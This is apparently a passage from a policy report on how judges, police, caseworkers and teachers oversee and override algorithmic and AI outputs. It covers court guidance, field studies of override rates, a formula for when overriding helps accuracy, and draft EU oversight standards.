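Point 8(a) does not cover AI systems made for the parties' lawyers, because lawyers do not act on the court's behalf, but court-appointed experts sometimes do. Suppose a court asks a psychologist for a report in a custody dispute, and she analyses the interviews with an AI system intended for such reports. That system may be high-risk. The psychologist can depart from its output, but the judge receives only her signed report and may not know that she used AI.

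### Rules that judges have made for themselves

The high-risk rules will not apply to these systems until December 2027, but judges already have non-binding guidance in CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which goes further than the AI Act on the freedom to override. The guidelines recommend that AI output should never bind a judge, that no judge should have to use it, and that judges should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. Judges should also not have to justify departing from a suggestion, which would rule out a form like the British immigration one, where users must give reasons only for rejections.

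CEPEJ also advises against designing these systems to be as persuasive as possible. It wants judges to take a critical, "even dissenting" attitude to the system's proposals and to keep consulting the original case law and documents.

CEPEJ suggests that procedural law should determine when a court uses AI, so that judges do not have to activate it themselves. This fits badly with the other recommendations, because a judge who does not opt out could find a draft in every new file before she has read the claim.

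Spain has chosen the opposite default. The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) governs the country's judges, and its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) has applied since 30 January 2026. Under the instruction, a system may generate a draft only when the judge wants one, and she must be able to change all of it before approving it. Her review must be personal, complete and critical. She may use only systems provided by the council or the justice authorities, except to study publicly available sources, and she may never enter case data into any other system. A judge who breaks these rules can face disciplinary proceedings.

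The CGPJ also declares that AI drafts never count as automated decisions, but it probably cannot settle that question for EU data protection law. If a judge approved hundreds of drafts without opening the files, a party could argue, as in the SCHUFA case, that the drafts were the real decisions.

The council audits the systems that judges use, and a government bill would also make the council's data protection directorate the market surveillance authority for high-risk court systems. This protects judges from government supervision. But the council's documentation centre has supported some of the projects to draft judgments, so the council may have to inspect software it helped to develop.

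An early disciplinary case concerned confidentiality more than oversight. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), a judge at a provincial court uploaded the case documents to ChatGPT, had it draft the judgment and forgot to delete his own questions from the text. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the judge in what seems to be the same case was fined €1,000 for improperly disclosing information. The leftover questions suggest that he had not read the final text closely, but checking every line would not have changed the reported ground for the fine.

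Portugal's administrative and tax courts adopted an ethics charter on AI in March 2025, according to an opinion by the country's judicial council (CSM, 2026).

### A small claim, from draft to judgment

CEPEJ recommends trying out AI drafts in payment orders, small claims and other standardised cases where all the evidence is in documents. In a hypothetical case, a heating engineer claims €1,800 for repairing a boiler. The customer replies that it failed again after nine days and that he has already paid €600. The file has 40 pages, including a bank statement and several emails.

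The system drafts a four-page judgment that orders the customer to pay €1,800. According to the draft, he accepted the repair and did not complain in time. The judge finds the €600 payment on the bank statement. She can correct the draft by changing the sum to €1,200 and adding a sentence about it.

Then she finds an email in which the customer complained on the tenth day, so the reason for the whole decision no longer holds. She now has to decide whether the repair was defective, which the draft doesn't cover, and she may have to ask the parties for more evidence. If she changed only the sum in the order, the judgment would contradict the case file.

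To adopt such a draft responsibly, she would have to read the claim, the defence and the documents that either side relies on, preferably before reading the draft. She would also have to check that the cited provisions and precedents exist and support the point. CEPEJ recommends automatic checks of citations against official databases and wants systems to identify the source of each statement. But these measures only check what the draft contains. The missing email is an omission, like the unmarked cancers in the mammography experiments, so she can find it only by reading the file.

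A judge who reads the file can still save time by using an AI draft, whereas a teacher who reads every essay might lose all the benefit of AI grading. Suppose the judge needs 40 minutes to read the file and 60 to write a judgment. With a draft, she still spends 40 minutes reading but only 20 checking and correcting the text, so she finishes in 60 minutes instead of 100.

If she rejects the outcome, however, she spends 40 minutes on the file, 20 on the draft and 60 writing her own judgment. The total is 120 minutes, more than she would have needed without the draft. The drafts save her time overall if she can use more than a third of them, but in each case disagreeing takes her an hour longer than agreeing. CEPEJ can free her from explaining why she departed from the draft, but she still has to give the parties reasons for her decision, and the draft gives reasons for only one side.

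The judge could also read only the four pages and sign after ten minutes, and the judgment would look the same as one she had checked. "A signature is not oversight," according to *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a presentation that the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) gave to CEPEJ's network.

An appeal is a weak safeguard here because many countries restrict appeals in small cases. Mistakes may therefore go uncorrected in these cases, which seem the safest for testing AI drafts because little money is at stake. CEPEJ would give parties the right to know which parts of a judgment AI helped to write. The customer would then at least know to check whether the judgment mentions his email.

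### Deciding before asking for a draft

The judge could avoid the extra hour by deciding the case herself and then asking for a draft that supports her decision. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Rodriguez, an American federal judge in Texas, sometimes does this in an area of law he knows well. He prepares and decides the case before having AI draft the ruling. He has not asked the system for a recommendation, so he spends no extra time departing from one.

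Judge Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, recommends a similar sequence. A judge who turns to AI before reading the record and hearing the arguments risks letting it shape her analysis. He adds that even when the judge decides first, if a prompt signals a conclusion, the tool tends to argue for it rather than challenge it.

A judge can discover a mistake by writing out her reasons. If she has decided against the customer because his complaint came too late, she may notice while explaining this that it was on time. A language model can write a fluent explanation whether or not the complaint was late. Deciding first and then having the model write the reasons therefore protects her from the system's errors but may leave more of her own uncorrected. She could also ask the model for the best argument against her decision, but she would need time to consider it.

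Few American federal judges seem to use AI routinely. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of judges who answered a survey in late 2025 had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Only 112 of the 502 judges in the random sample replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

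In October 2025, CEPEJ asked members of its network whether courts in their countries used generative AI, and 46% of the 33 respondents said yes. They mostly mentioned summaries and other editorial help, and none mentioned numerical estimates of legal outcomes. Tools that help with legal research and drafting also became more common during 2025. Of the 51 tools CEPEJ added to its public list that year, 33 offer decision support, a broad category that includes summaries. A Bulgarian tool produces draft judicial acts from selected case law, and Germany's StruKI project helps courts process applications for legal aid and prepare cost orders in mass proceedings.

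### Experiments with judges and language models

A judge who departs from a system's draft improves the decision only if her view of the case is better than the system's. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model's legal reasoning on cases that human judges had already decided in experiments by Spamann and Klöhn. The experiments varied facts that should matter in law and facts that should not, such as how sympathetic a party was. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did. But its decisions closely resembled those of a group of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges.

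Results varied by model in the companion experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50% and behaved more like the human judges. A judge would therefore be wise to override some models far more often than others.

Both studies used invented cases for good reasons. The right answer in a real case is often contested, most disputes end without a published judgment, and a judgment that was published may be in the model's training data. But the facts of an invented case are already set out. In the boiler case, the hard part was finding the email, and a model that applies the law correctly to incomplete facts can still reach the wrong result.

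A judge who departs from precedent out of sympathy may also not have made an error. If the law leaves her no discretion, she probably has. If it requires her to decide what is reasonable or fair, she may be right to consider the party's circumstances, and an experiment that counts every such departure as a mistake would underrate her. I take these results as a reason not to assume that a judge's changes improve a draft, but not as a reason to discourage changes.

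The largest field experiment took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without access to the assistant.

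Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as judges who had access but took only the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% above the average district. Appeal rates fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments did not decline.

Those results are encouraging for productivity but are weaker evidence about oversight. A party may not appeal because it lacks the money or never learns that the judgment overlooked a document. Mehmood and colleagues measured writing quality partly with a language model, whose ratings they had validated with experts, but a well-written judgment can still rest on the wrong facts.

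The chat logs give more direct evidence of what judges delegated to JudgeGPT. In about a fifth of requests, judges asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Trained judges were more likely to decide for themselves and use the assistant only to write up their reasons. They also asked fewer broad legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk, and requested more editing and summaries. Most of the training in the medical experiments only warned people about errors, but this course also moved judges towards tasks in which errors are easier to notice.

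The increase in resolved cases may not carry over to the EU. The EU has more than ten times as many judges per capita as Pakistan, and only about a quarter of the judges in the experiment were familiar with language models beforehand. The effect of training seems more likely to carry over, since EU judges have the same difficulty verifying an answer to a broad legal question.

### Scores that predict reoffending

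Some courts receive a score that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The European Commission classifies the systems that produce these scores under point 6(d) of Annex III, which concerns law enforcement, even when a criminal court uses them. The filter cannot exempt them because they profile people. Courts also use systems that estimate the risk of domestic violence, for example before issuing a restraining order. These fall under point 6(a), and the filter cannot exempt them either.

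The Act bans predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A score for someone already convicted can be lawful because it also relies on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software that only checks a probation officer's form for missing fields or conflicting dates can be exempt.

Other people can often depart from a score before the judge does. The Commission's examples include systems for prisons and for probation officers who prepare assessments for parole decisions. In Catalonia, prison staff rather than judges change the scores of RisCanvi, the prison system's risk tool. Suppose such a tool rates a prisoner as high-risk and a psychologist lowers the rating to medium because the prisoner has completed a treatment programme. If the judge then refuses parole, she departs from the psychologist's assessment, but her decision is consistent with the tool's original rating. An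 override log at the prison would record the psychologist's change but not the judge's decision. The report to the judge should include the original score, the change and the reason for it, so that she can weigh the rating properly.

The CGPJ prohibits Spanish judges from using AI to profile people, predict their behaviour or assess their risk unless the law expressly authorises it.

In theory, a judge and an algorithm should correct each other's mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, explains that judges can consider circumstances the algorithm cannot see, while the algorithm treats the same information more consistently. For example, a judge may know from the hearing that a defendant has just found a job, but she may also be stricter on some days than on others. The combination works only if she overrides the algorithm's score because of information like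 the new job, rather than because she happens to be stricter that day. The review warns that judges may either distrust AI advice or rely on it too much.

Neither the judge nor the tool starts with a clear advantage in accuracy. The EDPS cites a 2018 study by Dressel and a co-author in which people predicted rearrests about as well as COMPAS, an American risk tool. A second opinion can still help when both are equally accurate, because they may be wrong about different people. But if a judge and a tool both rely mainly on age and criminal record, they will often make the same mistakes, and neither will correct the other.

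Researchers have trouble finding out whether judges make better decisions when they depart from a risk score. If a judge detains someone the score rated as safe to release, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. If she releases someone the score rated as dangerous, people can see what he does. Only her lenient departures can therefore visibly turn out to be wrong, which also gives a cautious judge a reason to prefer strict ones. *Man and machine* describes a wider difficulty in comparing people with algorithms. Experiments can give both the same task but make it unrealistic, while in studies of real courts it is hard to isolate a fair comparison.

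Counting how often a judge agrees with a score does not show how often she relied on it. Suppose she follows the score in 20 of 100 cases and decides the other 80 herself. If her own view matches the score in 70% of those 80, she agrees with it in 76 cases, although it determined only 20 of her decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also distinguishes between following a score and agreeing with it in its model of how judges respond to pretrial scores, which courts use to decide whom to release before trial.

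In one version of the model, judges become more responsive to a score when they see it in a larger share of their cases. If that is right, a trial that shows the score in half of a judge's cases would underestimate how much she would rely on it if every file contained one. Researchers would still have to test this assumption, but it matters for any court that wants to try out a system before buying it.

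Most of the new tools in EU courts work with text, so research on scores only partly applies to them. A judge who disregards a score can write the same judgment she would have written anyway, but if she disregards a draft, she has to write the replacement text herself. However, the parties and a higher court can examine her written reasons, whereas a score may influence her without leaving a trace.

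Nobody yet knows how European judges behave with either. CEPEJ found that countries do not systematically collect data on how AI affects their courts, and that there is no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. A court could keep each draft and compare it with the final judgment, but simply counting edited drafts would give a corrected comma in the boiler judgment the same weight as the discovery of the missing email.

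## What override rates show, and whether overriding improves decisions

European courts collect little data on how often judges depart from AI systems. Better records exist for three older tools used in Polish job centres, Spanish police stations and an American child-protection hotline. Staff in Poland and Spain reportedly accepted nearly every output. Hotline staff often departed from the tool, and did so more often when its score was wrong.

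### Two tools that staff rarely contradicted

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes a computer tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people by how employable they seemed. The tool's questions had fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. An algorithm turned the answers into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

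The clerks who rarely went against this algorithm knew that the system recorded every change. The rules also made it difficult to change someone's category. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that unemployed people had no right of appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, recommended creating one. Its report drew on statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people.

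Calculating an override rate would require the number of profiles assigned and the number changed, so "rarely" is not enough. Even an exact rate could miss some of the clerks' influence. If a clerk steered a man towards a different one of the 22 answers, the algorithm might give him the profile she wanted, with no override to record.

Spain has a figure, though an old one, for how often police officers override its VioGén system. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. A police officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the assigned level in 95% of cases.

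Eticas took this figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. In The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), officials give a figure of about 95%, which may be a newer count or the same one. The police introduced a new version of the questionnaire in 2019, and the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The 2014 figure therefore can't show how officers use the system today.

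The 95% is the share of cases in which officers left the score unchanged, although Eticas writes at one point that 95% of officers left it unchanged. These are different claims, though both would be true if 5 officers in 100 changed every score, the other 95 changed none, and all handled the same number of cases.

Officers may raise the level but not lower it, so the remaining 5% are all increases. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot record her disagreement.

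The figure also does not show whether officers should have overridden the scores more often. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the victims (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. But between 2015 and 2021, 87% to 94% of active cases were at those two levels, according to official statistics reproduced by Eticas. The comparison is rough because the killings go back to 2007, but it suggests that the scores contained information about danger. Judging the officers would require knowing what they could have learned about those 55 women that the questionnaire did not capture.

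In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, Martínez Garay (2025) doubts that VioGén counts as AI under the AI Act, because it does not adapt after deployment. The Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt, so others could read the definition as covering VioGén.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. It uses county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal is high enough, the screen displays a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval before they can decide not to investigate.

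A technical fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. The county's data covered 11,802 reports with 27,575 records of individual children. The researchers excluded reports without a score and those where staff had no choice.

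Staff investigated 66% of the cases flagged as mandatory and 57% of those where the flag was wrong, so they overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the wrong ones. The override rate for correct flags must have been somewhat lower than 34%, because that figure includes the wrong flags.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. These decisions appear to have been sound, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range. When scores were too high, staff noticeably corrected for it only in the highest range.

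De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff heard the caller's account and could look up the correct records themselves. Staff had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so those who start after its introduction might do less well.

The study counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the study does not show how often staff noticed when this happened. Most of the miscalculated scores were also close to the correct ones.

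### The racial gap

A second group of researchers examined whether staff made the tool's decisions fairer. Cheng and co-authors published the original study in 2022, and the county then sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children about whom staff had a choice.

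| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff therefore kept the gap 10.8 points smaller than it would have been if the county had followed the tool automatically. But the actual gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool, so staff mostly prevented the tool from widening an existing disparity.

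The 17.9-point figure also depends on the assumption that the tool alone would have sent every high-scoring child for investigation, 58% of the total. If the county had investigated only children with a mandatory flag, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in the same data. That gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the one staff produced.

The accuracy figures are less reliable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 51.0% accurate, compared with 46.5% for staff who used it. The corrected data reversed the order, with 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. They also warn that decisions based on a prediction affect the outcome used to test it, because a child whom nobody investigates is less likely to be removed from home, whatever the danger.

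### Why the rates cannot be compared

The Spanish officers changed about 5% of the outputs and the Allegheny staff departed from 34%, but these rates do not measure how independent each group was.

| Tool | What staff could do | Reported departures | Counted among | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiles | Change a profile, on the record | Rare | Profiles | Researchers' accounts |
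| VioGén | Raise the risk level | About 5% | Assessed cases | Thesis from 2014 |
| Allegheny | Reject a flag with a supervisor's approval | 34% | Flagged reports | County records |

The Spanish figure covers cases at every risk level, while the American one covers only reports with a mandatory flag. An Allegheny score without a flag came with no recommendation, so researchers would have to decide what counts as departing from a score of 12, for example. A judge can depart from a draft judgment in many places, so researchers would have to decide which changes count as an override.

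The timing of the output also matters. The German radiologists who rejected 52% of the safety-net alerts they saw had already reached the opposite conclusion when the alerts appeared, whereas a Spanish officer sees the system's risk level before she has to choose one.

Differences in logging can also distort comparisons of override rates. If one hospital records every changed word and another records only changed diagnoses, the first will report more overrides even if doctors at both behave the same way.

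Finally, the rate depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *H* the error-catching rate and *F* the needless-override rate. (In the earlier formula for blame, *F* was a cost.) The share of all outputs that the overseer overrides is then

(1 − *a*)*H* + *aF*.

An overseer who catches half of all errors and overrides 5% of correct outputs will override 14% of all outputs if the system is 80% accurate, but only 5.9% if it is 98% accurate. Her skill and independence are the same in both cases.

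### When overriding raises accuracy

The same three quantities show whether the overseer improves the decisions. For a yes/no output, such as pass or fail, overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer, and overriding a correct one always produces a wrong answer. Out of all outputs, she corrects a share of (1 − *a*)*H* and spoils a share of *aF*, so accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*H* − *aF*.

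With *H* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.05, the results are as follows:

| System alone | After overriding | Change in points | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | +6.0 | 71% |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 | 53% |
| 95% | 92.75% | −2.25 | 34% |
| 98% | 94.1% | −3.9 | 17% |

This overseer lowers overall accuracy once the system's own accuracy passes *H*/(*H* + *F*), which here is 90.9%. If the system were 98% accurate, she would lower accuracy even if she caught every error, because she would correct 2% of the outputs and make another 4.9% wrong.

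When an output has more than two options, such as a mark out of 20, the balance can be worse because she may replace one wrong answer with another. *H* should then count only the errors she corrects.

A hospital that buys a better system therefore cannot assume that its old review procedure will still help. But the two rates may change too. Doctors who learn that the system is usually right may reject fewer correct outputs but also look less carefully for errors. If *H* falls to 0.3 and *F* to 0.005, overriding raises accuracy from 98% to 98.1%. An overseer can therefore still improve slightly on a very accurate system if she almost never overrides its correct outputs.

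A teacher can do better if she knows where the system is weak. Suppose a system decides whether 1,000 exam scripts pass. It is wrong on 12 of 40 handwritten scans and on 8 of the other 960 scripts, so its overall accuracy is 98%. As before, the teacher corrects 50% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions. If she reviews every script, she corrects 10 errors and adds 49. If she reviews only the scans, she corrects 6 and adds between 1 and 2. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the system is only 70% accurate on the scans, so a larger share of her overrides are corrections.

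### What accuracy leaves out

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they plainly are not in VioGén. According to Spain's interior ministry, about 14% of women whom the system rated at low risk reported being harmed again. Suppose officers review 1,000 such women, of whom 140 will be harmed, and raise the risk level for 42 of the 140 and 86 of the other 860. The number of correct ratings falls from 860 to 816, but 42 endangered women get more protection. The overrides are worth it if failing to protect an endangered woman is more than about twice as bad as protecting a woman unnecessarily.

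*La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by the system's developers, similarly argues that the police can accept more false alarms because many protective measures concern the victim and do not restrict the accused man's rights. It considers a high rate of missed danger among women rated low-risk unacceptable. That would also be a good reason to let officers raise the risk level but not lower it. However, false alarms use up police time, and the book warns that too much intervention in low-risk cases can backfire.

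Accuracy also does not show whom the errors affect. Two child-protection offices could each investigate 50 families needlessly, but at one office 40 of those families might be Black. Overrides that replace an error about one family with an error about another leave accuracy unchanged but may make decisions more or less fair.

Some people are entitled to more than a correct result. The customer in the boiler dispute, for example, is entitled to a judgment that deals with his arguments. If the draft ignores his email and the judge overrides it for that reason, the decision improves even if he still has to pay the same amount. A judge who changes drafts at random has not done her job, even if she reaches the right result.

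### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as in most oversight, that shortfall was 0.27 standard deviations.

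The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination outperformed both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI did, the combination scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone.

In one of the experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. People working alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI, they reached 69% on the reviews, 4 points below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, 17 points above it. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

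This supports what the formula implies about improving systems, but most of the AI in those experiments is now outdated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, since few experiments also tested the AI alone. It looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

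Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments may have caused this. The finding still fits the example of the teacher who reviews only the handwritten scans.

The right comparison depends on the decision an organisation faces. A court that cannot legally let software decide cases needs to know whether judges do better with the software than without it, and the average result in these experiments is encouraging. A hospital deciding whether a person should be able to overrule a very accurate system also needs to know how the system performs alone.

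A field trial suggests that people can improve on even a good prediction. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases at another American child-protection agency that used a similar score. Teams could consult the score in randomly chosen cases and were free to ignore it. In those cases, children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower than in the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

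The teams' notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to facts it did not include, such as recent changes in a family. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. An override rate would not have measured this change in attention. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but the estimate is indirect because it was legally and practically impossible to let the algorithm decide.

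### Whether oversight excuses bad systems

The most serious objection to relying on overrides is that they may do harm even when nobody uses them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, which either restricted fully automated decisions, stressed human discretion or required "meaningful" human input. According to Green, most research shows that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires.

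He argues that such policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer complaints about an inaccurate or biased algorithm by pointing to the official who may overrule it, and keep using the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official.

His example is a Black man whom the Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed the investigators and insisted that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet the chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

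Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, an American risk tool. The court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they did not determine the sentence, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the scores are useful only if they change some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether they were good enough to do that.

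Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using any algorithm it does not trust without frequent overrides. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to obtain public approval before using it.

His evidence about people's abilities now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff corrected many errors, and Grimon and Mills have since found benefits in a randomised trial. In both places, staff had information that the tool lacked. His conclusion remains much more plausible for an overseer who has only the information the system has and is less accurate than the system.

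Besides human oversight, the AI Act sets separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and its fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the teacher who missed a wrong mark. This answers part of the objection, but most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and a school can still blame the teacher in front of parents.

Another reply is that overrides serve accountability as well as accuracy. If nobody can overrule the system, a reviewer who knows that a suspended courier was in hospital cannot correct the error. If she can overrule it, she can also be asked why she did not. That is a good reason to keep the power to override even where routine overriding would lower accuracy, though it is fair to hold the reviewer responsible only if she had the time and information to use that power.

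The most practical reply comes from Green's own proposal, which would allow oversight that an agency has shown to work. The AI Act's impact assessment does not require such evidence, but institutions can still collect it. The child-protection agencies did so by running a randomised trial and giving outside researchers their records.

Allegheny also shows why individual overrides are not enough. Staff made up for many of the wrong scores but apparently did not discover the technical fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the screen had displayed the data used for each score. Otherwise, someone at the county would have had to compare overrides across many families to see that the tool was broken.

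## How to test whether oversight works

To show that teachers can override a marking system, a school could first test the on-screen controls. Someone changes a 9 to a 13, checks that the new mark reaches the register, and then tries to recall a mark that has already been sent out. This shows only that the functions work. To find out whether teachers use them when they should, the school has to show them wrong marks during their normal workload and count how many they change.

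The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not describe such a test. A European standard now in draft may do so.

### What the draft standard covers

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN has published the draft's table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its headings include:

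- the time available to react, overload and conflict, and cases where nobody can technically intervene in real time;
- measures for reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously;
- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it;
- separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe state.

The heading on testing is the most promising because Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias, a weakness that Laux and Ruschemeier criticised. But we cannot tell from the heading who has to test whom, or what result would be good enough. The two headings on automation bias also share a page with the start of the next topic, so the draft cannot go into much detail on either.

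According to DIN, the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It also has a clause on measures that deployers carry out, but it may give schools few rules on staffing.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. The European trade union confederation explains in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) that anyone with a stake in such drafts can comment on them, even without belonging to a national standards body. A teachers' union could have asked for a limit on essays per hour. The outcome does not appear to be public yet.

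Such a request might not change the first edition. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the national bodies approve a draft at the comment stage, there is no final vote and the comments go into the next version. If this applies to prEN 18229-3, the first edition could appear sooner but keep its weaknesses.

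### What a finished standard would change

Standards are voluntary, and a provider may show in another way that people can oversee its system. But if a product follows a standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product complies with the law, as the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. The Commission checks a standard against the Act before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

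Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption covers only Articles 9 to 15, and only as far as the standard deals with them. The Commission restates this in its *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. The presumption therefore helps the provider with Article 14, but a school that buys a compliant program and gives its teacher 90 seconds per essay could still be in breach of Article 26.

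For now, prEN 18229-3 is not binding, and following it gives providers no presumption of conformity. If the Commission cites it, a document written by a private committee will largely determine what providers must do about overload and automation bias. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that outsiders cannot see who sits on that committee or read its minutes, and that a few large companies dominate it.

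The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examines complaints about EU institutions but cannot force them to act. In her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that harmonised standards are part of EU law. The Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished standards but has not decided whether that interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

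She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. This matters for oversight because, if a requirement to test for automation bias disappeared between two drafts, a patients' group would currently struggle to find out who had wanted it removed.

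### A checklist for the EU's own offices

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more detailed advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper defines oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A school cannot meet that definition just by showing that its software has an override box. The paper recommends regular external audits of both the software and the staff's work, including how much staff rely on the outputs and whether they would do better to make their own judgment before seeing them.

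In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Several items would produce evidence an inspector could examine, though each leaves something unresolved.

| Item on the checklist | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The task description states that the operator may override | Whether her manager tolerates it |
| Each operator has a maximum workload per shift | Whether the maximum is low enough, since the EDPS names no figure |
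| The organisation records and analyses all overrides | Which accepted outputs were wrong |
| Auditors examine a sample of decisions, for example 10% | Errors outside the sample |
| Staff regularly face planted errors, and the organisation measures their accuracy and speed | Whether real errors are as easy to spot |

The task description would have helped the teacher whose head punished her for changing 30 marks, because he could hardly have called the changes unauthorised. The Ombudsman had earlier gone further and suggested that the Commission's working procedures *encourage* staff to depart from an AI system's suggestions in specific situations, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability*. The checklist also requires that operators be able to halt a whole system over a suspected fault without risking reprisals.

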